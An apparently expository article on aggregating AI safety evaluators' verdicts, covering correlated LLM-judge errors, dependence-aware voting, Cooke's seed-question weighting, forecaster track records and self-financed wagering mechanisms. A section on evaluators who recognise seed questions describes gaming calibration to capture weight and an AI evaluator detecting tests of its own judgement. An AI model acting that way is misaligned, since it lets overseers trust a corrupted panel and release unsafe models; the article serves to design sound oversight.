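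Dependence in this study means being wrong on the same items. Kohli gave each judge a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges. On MNLI the mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members made the same kinds of errors at the same rates but voted independently. The simulation allowed for some questions being harder than others.

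| Question set | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |

The real panel fell short of the simulated one by 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 percentage points on the three sets, and did worse than its best member on two of them. For a safety organiser, the most worrying result is that when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 of the MNLI questions, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. With independent errors, the rate should have been about 0.02%.

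Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers, and the most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Going from five judges to nine added only 0.22 effective votes.

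Kohli also found that weighting the judges was not a reliable fix. Weighting them by accuracy, which requires knowing some of the right answers, raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that estimates each judge's error rates without known answers lowered it to 70.7%. Across all the tests, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel. A method that used the correlations closed 21% on one set but did worse than a plain majority on another.

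Kohli treats the majority human answer as correct, so on questions that divide people, a judge may be marked wrong for a defensible reading. This also favors humans in the comparison, because any mistake that most people make counts as correct. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six independent votes. Deciding what a sentence implies is also very different from deciding whether a model is safe. Still, the figure of about two votes held up across different prompts and in a separate test where judges picked the better of two chatbot answers.

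### When the pattern of votes matters

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) defines dependence more finely. Two judges are dependent if, among items with the same true answer, one judge's vote still helps to predict the other's. The paper uses a model from the physics of magnets in which each judge has its own leaning and each pair has a coupling, a number that is positive if the two tend to vote yes together. If the couplings are the same whichever answer is true, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that correct for the dependence, but this is generally not so when the couplings change with the true answer.

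One of their theorems concerns judges who are all better than chance but sometimes go wrong as a group. In an example that satisfies its conditions, 20% of the judges call a safe model dangerous. For 85% of dangerous models, 93% of the judges call the model dangerous, but for the other 15%, a shared blind spot means only 7% do. Each judge is then right about 80% of the time. Yet a rule that treats the votes as independent will clear 15% of the dangerous models, even with an unlimited number of judges. Somebody who knew the pattern could catch these models, because 93% of the judges call them safe, compared with 80% for models that really are safe. Real panels may not behave this way, but the theorem shows that adding more better-than-chance judges does not guarantee a correct verdict.

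Their smallest example has three judges and two equally likely answers, yes and no. Judge 1 votes no, and judges 2 and 3 vote yes. A calculation that uses each judge's correct error rates but assumes independence puts the probability of yes at 0.968, but the true probability is 0.038. The example is contrived, since judges 1 and 3 are wrong more often than right, but it shows that knowing each judge's error rates exactly isn't enough to combine their verdicts reliably.

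Balasubramanian and colleagues then tried their method on real tasks with six language models as judges. When the models judged whether a passage answers a question, a simple majority was right 80% of the time, a weighted majority 82%, and the version with changing couplings 90%. The figures were 69%, 72% and 79% for spotting toxic comments, and 60%, 61% and 68% for checking summaries of news articles.

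These gains are much larger than Kohli's, but the two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different tasks and Kohli didn't test a model with couplings that depend on the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues also don't compare their results with the best single judge, the comparison on which Kohli's panel did poorly. Their method needs no known answers, but it needs many votes. For a panel of five, the model has about thirty parameters, and they fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task. Collecting that much data may be practical for automated judges that grade thousands of outputs a day, but five organisations that each evaluate forty models a year would not supply enough.

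### Adding a different kind of evidence

If similar judges make similar mistakes, an organiser might replace one of them with a different source of evidence. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) tested this with computer code. Seven language models judged 3,241 solutions to programming problems, and the full set of tests for each problem determined which solutions were correct. By Kohli's measure, the seven judges were worth 2.61 votes. Shu replaced one randomly chosen judge with the result of running a fifth of the tests.

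The effective number of votes fell by only 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. All of the improvement came from decisions that the panel had made by four votes to three, because replacing a single vote can't overturn a larger majority. Those decisions made up 16.2% of the total, and accuracy on them rose by 11.2 percentage points.

The panel's error rate was highest on close votes, but these accounted for only 199 of its 569 errors. The other 370 had majorities large enough that replacing any one evaluator would not have changed the verdict. When the vote wasn't close, the panel still approved 39% of the faulty solutions. An organiser who orders extra tests only when the evaluators are closely split will save money but miss most of the errors.

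The panel of seven judges wasn't much use here. Approving every solution would have been nearly as accurate, since about 80% were correct. The best single judge scored 87.2%, and the partial tests alone scored 87.6%. The tests had an unfair advantage, though. They were a sample of the tests that determined which solutions were correct, so they could never reject a correct one, whereas an outside safety test could.

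The same arithmetic applies to an organiser who uses the median. Two of the five verdicts in the example are above 0.15 and three are below, so a new test that raised A's verdict above 0.15 would block the release. Under the simple average, changing one verdict always moves the result by a fifth of the change, however lopsided the panel. This is a good reason to collect probabilities and average them instead of counting votes.

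### When the experts are wrong together

Human experts can also share a bias. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, about five years ahead of the median forecast. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only fifteen problems, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

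One surprise on fifteen problems would prove little, but the same thing had happened before. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people made forecasts in 2022, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, did about equally well overall. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that both groups underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would therefore have left most of the error.

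*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Both groups expected AI to reach that level around 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match a group of top virologists. The experts' own estimates therefore implied that the current risk was five times their baseline, which averaging more of their baseline forecasts wouldn't have revealed.

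Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasts from 421 survey volunteers, most of whom expected very rapid AI progress. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on a research-engineering test and a difficult mathematics test, too high on a software test, and too low on the questions closest to safety. They expected AI to solve 62% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, but it solved 82%. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

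Weights might have reduced some of these errors, because the experts didn't all agree. In the institute's programming survey, a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems by 2030. An organiser who had known in advance whom to trust could have done better than the median. Weighting evaluators by their past performance is an attempt to identify those people in advance.

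A weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the verdicts, whatever the weights. If the true risk of Model M is 0.70, the organiser can give E all the weight and still get only 0.60. If all five evaluators understate every risk by 0.10, every weighted average will also be 0.10 too low. The effective-number formula does not detect this shared error, because correlation measures only errors that vary from one question to the next. If the evaluators' errors were otherwise uncorrelated, the formula would count them as five full evaluators even though every verdict included the same 0.10 understatement.

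## Weighting evaluators by their answers to test questions

To weight E and A differently, an organiser needs evidence about both that doesn't come from the question they disagree on. *Seed questions* can provide this evidence. They are test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know, but the evaluators don't. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the Classical Model, the best-known method for turning the evaluators' answers into weights. It sets the weights once, before anyone combines the real verdicts, whereas some other methods update them each round.

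### From ten answers to a weight

Experts answer Cooke's seed questions with ranges. Suppose the question is how many of the outside team's 200 attempts next month will get Model M to leave its test environment. Evaluator D answers 4, 12 and 30. The 4 is D's 5% quantile, meaning D sees a 5% chance that the true number is lower. The 12 is D's median, and the 30 is D's 95% quantile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, to which D gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

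When the true answers arrive, the organiser counts how many fell into each bin and checks whether the counts fit those probabilities. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, set out the calculation. For N seed questions,

T = 2N × (sum over the four bins of s ln(s/p)),

where s is the share of true answers that landed in a bin and p is the share the expert's probabilities imply. If those probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, T roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *calibration score* is the chance of getting a T at least as large as the one observed, so a score near zero means that the expert's ranges fit the answers badly.

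Suppose that C answers ten seed questions, and the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 into C's bins. Then

T = 20 × (2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89,

which gives a calibration score of 0.83. That is the best possible score with ten seeds, because nobody can have half an answer in a bin. A's true answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3. A's ranges should have contained nine answers out of ten and contained four, so T is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002.

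An expert could stay well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, which would tell the organiser little, so the *information score* rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organiser finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, then usually widens it by 10% at each end. The score is the sum over the bins of p ln(p/r), where p is the bin's probability and r is the share of the interval it covers. On an interval from 0 to 100, quantiles of 5, 50 and 95 score zero because they spread the probability evenly. Quantiles of 20, 30 and 40 score 1.16. For quantities that range over several orders of magnitude, the organiser does the same on a logarithmic scale.

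An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the average information score. If the calibration score is below a cutoff, the weight is zero. The organiser then uses the weights in a linear pool. With no cutoff, the five evaluators might come out like this:

| Evaluator | Verdict | True answers per bin | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.2% |
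| B | 0.10 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 8% |
| C | 0.10 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 33% |
| D | 0.20 | 1, 5, 3, 1 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 35% |
| E | 0.60 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 24% |

The combined probability is 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the simple average. Evaluator A has almost no weight despite giving the narrowest ranges, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores rarely differ more than a few-fold.

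A single answer can change these weights substantially. If one of E's ten answers had fallen in the third bin instead of the first, E's calibration score would have risen from 0.31 to 0.83 and the combined probability from 0.25 to 0.35.

The cutoff matters just as much. Cooke's method tries different cutoffs, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information. If that cutoff were 0.8, only C would remain, so the combined probability would be 0.10 and the organiser would release the model.

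The cutoff is also part of Cooke's proof that an expert who answers a large number of seed questions gets the highest expected weight by stating quantiles that match their true beliefs. Ten questions are too few for that proof to apply. An evaluator who knew all ten answers could set their quantiles so that five answers fell just below the stated median and five just above it, for a calibration score of 0.55. Deliberately placing one answer below the lowest quantile and another above the highest would raise the score to 0.83.

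Anyone who prefers yes-or-no seed questions could use the average Brier score instead, but Cooke objects that it can fail to show that an expert was wrong. If an expert says that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, the total Brier score is the same after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. But after 100 heads, another expert who had said 0.9 would have a much better score. The Brier score can therefore still rank experts, which is most of what a weighting scheme needs, even though it is a poor test of one expert's calibration.

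### Seven panels on nuclear accidents

Cooke and Goossens collected 45 expert panels that had used seed questions, on subjects from volcanoes and dams to banking. The panels covered 521 experts and about 67,000 individual probability distributions. The weighted pool scored higher than both the simple average and the best individual expert in 27 panels, measured by the product of calibration and information. In another 15, one expert received all the weight. The best expert scored highest in two panels, and the simple average scored highest in one, on the toxicity of ammonia.

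The safety studies among them include seven panels from a joint project of the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1990s. The project studied the uncertainty in models of where the wind carries radioactive material after a reactor accident, how fast it settles, how it moves through soil and animals, and how it affects people. The project chose its experts to represent different stakeholder groups equally, so it also gave them equal weight. The experts' answers to the seed questions make it possible to check how well equal weighting worked.

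| Panel | Experts | Seed questions | Calibration, performance weights | Calibration, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion in air | 8 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Wet deposition | 7 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Transport in animals | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Internal dose | 8 | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Transport in soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

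Dry deposition is the settling of particles onto surfaces without rain. Nobody could measure it for every combination of particle size, wind speed and surface that the models needed, so the seed questions asked about deposition speeds that researchers had measured under somewhat different conditions. Thirteen of the fourteen measured speeds were above the median of the equally weighted pool, when about seven should have been. Using that pool would have systematically underestimated how quickly fallout reaches the ground. Performance weighting avoided this error by relying entirely on one of the eight experts.

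The soil panel performed badly however its experts were weighted. All four had very low calibration scores, and a second look at the data turned up no explanation, so Cooke and Goossens attributed this to a small panel and bad luck. Without the seed questions, a regulator who averaged the four answers would have had no reason to distrust the result.

### Testing weights on questions they weren't fitted to

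These comparisons overstate how well performance weighting works, because Cooke and Goossens scored each pool on the same seed questions they had used to set its weights. They acknowledged this problem. The experts' real task was to estimate quantities that nobody could observe, so a pool can rarely be tested on the estimates that matter. Researchers usually cross-validate instead, setting the weights on some of the seed questions and scoring the pool on the rest.

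Colson and Cooke (2017) recount the dispute in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Robert Clemen raised the objection in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the pool on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of fourteen studies. If each method were equally likely to win a study, performance weights would do at least that well about 21% of the time. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same method to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40 studies.

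*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviewed these attempts and listed several biases. Colson and Cooke illustrate the main one with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. If weights depend on how well each expert fits the tosses, the two get equal weight and the pool gives heads 0.5. If one toss that landed tails is left out, the remaining tosses contain one extra head, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second and the pool gives tails only 0.32. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so each omission shifts weight towards the expert who gave the omitted result the lower probability. Over ten tosses, the pools built this way give the results a combined probability about a hundred times lower than the original pool does.

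The bias is real, because a new toss would be as likely to help the unequally weighted pool as to hurt it. But the example also shows that one observation can easily shift the weights between two equally good experts, which is a concern when weights are set using ten questions.

Colson and Cooke therefore held out larger groups. They took 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the pool on the remaining 20%, averaging over every possible split. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose the two test questions. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. Their combined score was, on average (a geometric mean), 1.44 times that of equal weights. When the same seeds both set the weights and tested them, the ratio was 3.36,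 so most of the apparent advantage came from the overlap. Results ranged from less than half the equal-weight score in one study to more than seven times that score in another.

The remaining advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, performance weights had about twice the information score of equal weights but only about 75% of their calibration score. The overall score is the product of the two, so performance weights still came out ahead. A regulator who plans evacuations around a 95% quantile might still prefer equal weights, because a range that is too narrow can leave people in the path of the fallout, while one that is too wide mostly wastes money.

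An organiser who wants a single number may care more about which pool's median was closer to the truth. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues had earlier tried nearly every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies, and Colson and Cooke report that the performance-weighted median was closer in 74% of about 75 million predictions. Those predictions all reuse the same few hundred seed questions, so their number is a poor guide to how certain the 74% is. The result is still the best evidence in this dispute that the weights improve a point estimate as well as narrow the range.

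Performance weights seem to help mostly when the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. Across the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was the best predictor of which studies would benefit. Performance weights had an average advantage of 1.54 in studies where that score was above 0.05, and 1.14 in the others. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions predicted the benefit.

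### Giving everything to one expert

The calibration score assumes that seed questions are independent, but organisers often choose several of the same kind so that they resemble the real question. If all fourteen deposition speeds were unusually high for a common reason, the experts on that panel made a single mistake that the score counts as thirteen.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated how dependence between seed questions affects the scores of perfectly calibrated experts. With ten independent seeds, 2.9% of these experts scored below 0.05, compared with 14.3% when the seeds were strongly dependent. With a hundred strongly dependent seeds, the share rose to 68.4%, because the test treated each additional question as new evidence.

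Calleo found the same problem in three real panels, which had each answered between 18 and 21 questions about political violence, terrorism or oil markets. The same kinds of quantity recurred across regions and periods, and the questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates varied with how Calleo modelled the dependence between questions. An organiser whose test questions cover ten successive versions of one AI model should expect a similar loss of information.

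Calleo also tested whether the weights improve predictions. Each simulated panel had eight experts and 20 seed questions, and the pool then predicted 40 new quantities. Calleo scored these predictions with a proper scoring rule for quantiles. In the table, lower scores are better, and equal weights would score 1.

| Panel | Seed questions | With Cooke's optimised cutoff | With no cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
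| Half the experts calibrated | independent | 0.952 | 0.830 |
| Half the experts calibrated | strongly dependent | 0.960 | 0.834 |
| Most experts calibrated | independent | 1.013 | 0.840 |
| Most experts calibrated | strongly dependent | 0.945 | 0.808 |

With the optimised cutoff, almost all the weight went to one or two experts, and the pool did little better than equal weights and in one case slightly worse. Without a cutoff, the weight was spread over the equivalent of about three or four experts, and the error fell by 16% to 19%. The cutoff probably helped less because a pool of one expert has no other experts' errors to offset its own, and because 20 questions are often too few to identify the best expert. The pattern was the same with independent seeds, so dependence didn't cause it.

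Correcting the calibration scores for dependence made them fairer to individual experts but didn't improve the pool. Without a cutoff and with strongly dependent seed questions, the corrected weights scored 0.858 and 0.829, slightly worse than the uncorrected ones. Calleo explains that an overly harsh score still hurts the bad experts most.

The simulation's result fits poorly with the 26 wins out of 33, since Colson and Cooke's cross-validation used the optimised cutoff. Part of the difference may come from how the studies measured performance. Colson and Cooke's measure, the product of calibration and information, heavily rewards narrow ranges, and a pool of one expert has narrower ranges than an average of eight. Calleo's measure penalises a narrow range whenever the truth falls outside it. But Calleo's experts were simulated, and Colson and Cooke didn't cross-validate weights without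 the cutoff, so the better performance of the spread-out weights still needs checking on real panels.

Dropping the cutoff also means Cooke's proof that evaluators maximise their expected weight by answering honestly no longer applies. With ten or twenty seed questions, the proof gave little assurance of honesty anyway, and an organiser would probably do better to spread the weight across more evaluators.

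### Seed questions for language models

Language models can answer hundreds of seed questions in minutes, which removes the main practical obstacle. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tested the idea on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. Each model gave a probability for every answer choice. In each subject, 20% of the questions served as seeds and the rest as the test.

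For each subject, Zheng and Zhang average the log score a model earned on the seeds and make its weight proportional to the exponential of that average, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct answers. A model that always gives the correct answer 0.9 therefore has twice the weight of one that always gives it 0.45. A single confident mistake can greatly reduce a model's weight. A model that gives the correct answer 0.9 on nine questions and 0.001 on the tenth has a geometric mean of only 0.46. Zheng and Zhang call their method "Cooke weighting", but it doesn't use quantiles, the chi-squared test or the cutoff, and it adds up scores question by question, which Cooke argued against.

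The first panel had three strong models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4. The second added four models of mixed quality. The results on MMLU-Pro were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy, three strong models | Accuracy, seven mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal averaging | 86.02% | 83.81% |
| Majority vote | 86.99% | 84.22% |
| One log-score weight per model | 86.86% | 86.99% |
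| Log-score weights by subject | 88.03% | 87.78% |
| Best single model | 87.77% | 87.97% |

Weighting by subject beat equal averaging by 2.0 percentage points with three models and by 4.0 with seven. On the easier MMLU, the difference was only 0.2 points for the strong panel, and a majority vote did slightly better than weighting by subject. This fits Kohli's finding that weighting nine judges by accuracy barely helped on one set of questions.

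Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best single model, came within a few tenths of a point of both weighted panels in accuracy, and results varied by about that much between random splits of the questions. Adding four weaker models to the three strong ones brought no gain, even with weights. The argument for the panel is that it made fewer confident mistakes. Claude gave more than 70% probability to a wrong answer on 3.29% of questions, compared with 1.82% for the weighted panel of seven. Equal averaging did about as well, at 1.76%, so the improvement came from averaging rather than the weights.

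Zheng and Zhang then added bad experts to the panels. Some answered at random, some were confidently wrong, and others always picked the same option. As the number of bad experts grew, majority voting deteriorated badly and equal averaging declined steadily, while log-score weights held up best. Separate weights for each subject added little here, because the bad experts were bad at every subject and one overall score was enough to identify them.

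A second test used experts whose reliability varied by subject. Five planted experts outnumbered three real models, and in one version the planted experts were reliable in general but confidently wrong about economics. Equal averaging then got 67.4% of the economics questions right, a majority vote 71.6%, a single weight per model 84.7%, and log-score weights by subject 88.9%. An organiser whose evaluators cover different kinds of risk should probably keep separate weights for each kind, such as cybersecurity and biology.

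Separate weights for each subject need more seed questions, however. With five per subject, the panel of seven models scored 85.9% using separate weights and 86.5% using one weight per model. With fifty per subject, separate weights did better, scoring 87.4% against 86.8%. Ten seed questions in total are far too few for separate weights, so a human panel with that many should use one weight per evaluator.

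### Whether seed performance carries over

In these experiments, the seeds and the real questions came from the same exam. A safety organiser's seeds have known answers, but the real question may concern an event that has never happened. Cross-validation can't show that good performance on the seeds carries over to such a question, because it only shows that people who do well on some seeds tend to do well on others. Cooke and Goossens concede that performance weights would make little sense if the differences in experts' performance disappeared outside the seeds.

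Cooke and Goossens describe one case in which the real answers became known. Five employees of a property investment firm estimated office rents in Dutch cities as seed questions, then the future rents of the firm's own buildings. A year later, Cooke and Goossens treated the new rents as additional seeds and scored all the rents together. The performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.82 and the equally weighted pool 0.005. This isn't a clean test, because those scores include the original seeds. On the original seeds, the medians of the equally weighted pool were slightly closer to the true values, which may matter more to an organiser who needs one number.

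Seed questions must draw on the knowledge that the real question requires. Performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict how experts perform in their own field, according to earlier work that Cooke and Goossens cite. Even questions from the right field can fail. A panel on space debris had to say how many tracked fragments had entered orbit in particular past years, but the experts had no year-by-year knowledge. A Dutch study of flood defences had better-matched seeds. They were about how predicted water levels compared with measured ones about two metres above normal, and the real questions were about the same comparison above 3.5 metres, where there were no measurements.

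The flood study is a good template for AI safety. An organiser can ask evaluators how often a model will bypass its access controls in a planned exercise, then ask about more serious failures of the same kind. The organiser is still guessing that evaluators who are accurate on the first questions will be accurate on the second. Ten seed questions also give very little information about how well evaluators judge extremes, because on average only one of the ten answers should fall outside a calibrated evaluator's 5% to 95% range. An evaluator can estimate common failures well and still be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

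The organiser can limit this problem by applying the weights only where the seed questions are relevant. If the seed questions were all about test results, the organiser could use performance weights to combine the evaluators' estimates of the chance that the model fails a test, and equal weights to combine their estimates of the chance of an incident after a failure or a pass.

### Evaluators who recognise the seeds

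Everything so far assumes that evaluators treat the seed questions and the real one alike. Suppose A works for the developer and can tell which questions are seeds. A answers those very carefully, gets the top calibration score of 0.83 and keeps the highest information score on the panel, which gives A 45% of the weight. If A then reports 0.01 for Model M, the combined probability is 0.14, and the organiser releases a model that the other four evaluators' weighted verdicts would have blocked.

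Zheng and Zhang's planted experts couldn't do this because they were as bad on the seed questions as on the test questions. The results therefore show protection against incompetence and unconcealed sabotage. A language model used as an evaluator might recognise a seed question by its style or from its training. If it can detect tests of its own safety, it might also detect these tests of its judgement.

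Seeds about the past are the easiest to spot, because a question about last year's test results plainly has an answer already. It is safer to ask only about future events and, once the verdicts are in, to choose by lottery which questions to investigate. Neither a person nor a model can then pick out the seeds, because nobody has chosen them yet. The drawback is the extra work. Cooke and Goossens estimate that most of their studies took one to three person-months, including writing the seed questions, whereas a single investigation on the scale of Apollo Research's pilot takes two person-years.

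## Asking evaluators to stake money on their probabilities

Seed questions can take months to write and resolve, so an organiser who has to decide about Model M soon may have no track record for anyone on the panel. Wagers don't require one. Evaluators usually have some idea of how good their own evidence is, so an organiser who makes them risk money on their verdicts might learn which of them are sure.

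An ordinary betting pool is a poor way to find out evaluators' probabilities. Suppose the evaluators bet on whether Model M will cause an incident and, as at a racetrack, those who bet correctly share the whole pot in proportion to their bets. D, who thinks the chance is 0.20, should bet on an incident only if less than 20% of the pot is on that side. D's best bet therefore depends on everyone else's, and the organiser learns only which side D took.

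Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, propose a *wagering mechanism* without either problem. Each evaluator submits a probability and a wager, once. After resolution, the organiser scores every probability on a scale from 0 to 1 with a proper scoring rule, returns the wagers, and adds or subtracts

payout = wager × (own score − wager-weighted mean score of the panel).

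Suppose each evaluator stakes $10 and the score is one minus the Brier gap. If an incident happens, E scores 0.84 and the panel's mean score is 0.3355, so E gains $10 × (0.84 − 0.3355), or $5.05. The last column of the table gives each evaluator's expected profit, calculated from their own probability.

| Evaluator | Verdict | Payout, incident | Payout, no incident | Profit the evaluator expects |
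|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | −$2.38 | +$0.82 | $0.66 |
| B | 0.10 | −$1.46 | +$0.75 | $0.53 |
| C | 0.10 | −$1.46 | +$0.75 | $0.53 |
| D | 0.20 | +$0.25 | +$0.45 | $0.41 |
| E | 0.60 | +$5.05 | −$2.76 | $1.93 |

These payouts are the same as if every pair of evaluators had made a separate bet. After an incident, E collects $1.49 from A, $1.30 each from B and C, and $0.96 from D. With the Brier score, the evaluator in each bet whose report was closer to the true probability makes money on average.

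### What the payout rule guarantees

The weighted-score mechanism is incentive-compatible for evaluators who care only about their expected payout. E's score enters the formula twice, once directly and once in the panel's mean with a weight of one fifth, so the only part of E's payout that depends on E's report is $8 times E's score. Since the score is proper, E maximizes its expected payout by reporting 0.60, whatever the others report.

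*Budget balance* means that the payouts sum to zero, so the organiser pays nothing. If every evaluator stakes $1,000 and D reports 0.05 instead of an honest 0.20, D's expected payout falls by $18. The same misreport cost D $22.50 when the organiser paid each evaluator $1,000 times their score, but the organiser could owe almost $5,000 a question. The wager gives D nearly the same incentive to report honestly, funded by the evaluators instead of the organiser.

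*Individual rationality* means that honest evaluators, judging by their own beliefs, never expect to lose money. All five evaluators in the table expect a profit, for a total of $4.04. The payouts sum to zero, so these expectations can't all be right, but the evaluators are willing to play because they disagree.

*Sybilproofness* means that evaluators gain nothing by splitting a wager among several identities. An earlier scheme by Kilgour and Gerchak pays each participant their score minus the average of the others' scores. If E entered it twice, E's expected gain would rise from 0.24 to 0.39. Under the weighted-score mechanism, two accounts with $5 each earn exactly what one account with $10 earns. Sybilproofness matters for panels of language models because a developer can register extra copies almost for free. A duplicate of E would also move the simple average from 0.21 to 0.275, but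 would not move an average weighted by wagers if the two copies split E's wager.

*Normality* means that if a change to one evaluator's report raises that evaluator's expected payout, nobody else's expected payout rises. Evaluators therefore have a reason to outdo one another and to keep useful evidence to themselves. Withholding evidence helps keep the verdicts independent but may make them less accurate.

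Lambert and colleagues prove that a mechanism must follow the weighted-score formula if its payouts vary smoothly with the reports and don't depend on who the evaluators are, and if it satisfies incentive compatibility, budget balance, normality and sybilproofness. The organiser can still choose the proper scoring rule, and can use different rules for different total wagers. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) adds the requirement that a report closer to the true probability always earns more on average. Only the Brier score meets this requirement, though a constant can shrink all the payouts.

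The theorem also means that the organiser cannot let anyone win more than they staked, even an evaluator who alone foresees an unlikely disaster. At a racetrack, by contrast, someone who backs a long shot can win many times their bet.

Scores also have to stay within a fixed range, because otherwise an evaluator could lose more than the wager. That rules out the ordinary log score, but the organiser could forbid reports below 0.001 or above 0.999 and rescale the log score to run from 0 to 1. On a $10 wager, reporting 0.001 for a risk of 0.01 would then cost an evaluator about 1.6 cents on average. This is 25 times as much as under the Brier score, but still unlikely to worry anyone.

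None of this solves the problem of blocked releases. If the organiser returns the wagers after blocking a model, E still does better by reporting 0.30, which now earns about $1.20 in expectation. Wagers are therefore safer on questions that will resolve regardless of what the panel reports, such as planned tests.

### Profit without risk

D makes money whether or not an incident happens. In *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Devanur and colleagues call this *arbitrage* and explain how it can occur. When other people disagree, someone who reports a probability between theirs can be guaranteed a profit.

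Suppose an evaluator F knows nothing about Model M but has seen the other five verdicts. F stakes $10 and reports their average, 0.21. That report beats the five evaluators' mean score by 0.0404 whatever the outcome, so F is certain to win $0.34. F would also risk no loss with any report between about 0.185 and 0.29. D's 0.20 lies in the corresponding range for the other four verdicts, so D unintentionally made a guaranteed profit.

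Arbitrage doesn't undermine incentive compatibility, because an evaluator with a real belief still expects to earn the most by reporting it. Chen and colleagues also point out that nobody can calculate the safe report in a one-shot mechanism without seeing the others' reports in time. But the safe range in the example is more than ten percentage points wide, so someone who had followed the panel for a few years might well guess a number inside it and collect money from evaluators who had done the work.

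Chen and colleagues remove the sure profit by changing the comparison. In one version of their mechanism, the organiser averages the other evaluators' probabilities and subtracts the score this average would have earned from the evaluator's own score. The organiser then multiplies the difference by the same factor as before, $8 here. For E, the others' average is 0.1125.

| Participant | Payout, incident | Payout, no incident |
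|---|---|---|
| A | −$2.72 | +$0.48 |
| B | −$1.83 | +$0.37 |
| C | −$1.83 | +$0.37 |
| D | −$0.16 | +$0.04 |
| E | +$5.02 | −$2.78 |
| Organiser | +$1.52 | +$1.52 |

Evaluators still have an incentive to report honestly and can't gain by splitting their wagers, but the organiser keeps the money they would have made through arbitrage. In another version, the organiser keeps nothing if every evaluator put the probability of an incident below one half and no incident followed, which would be the usual result for a panel judging fairly safe models.

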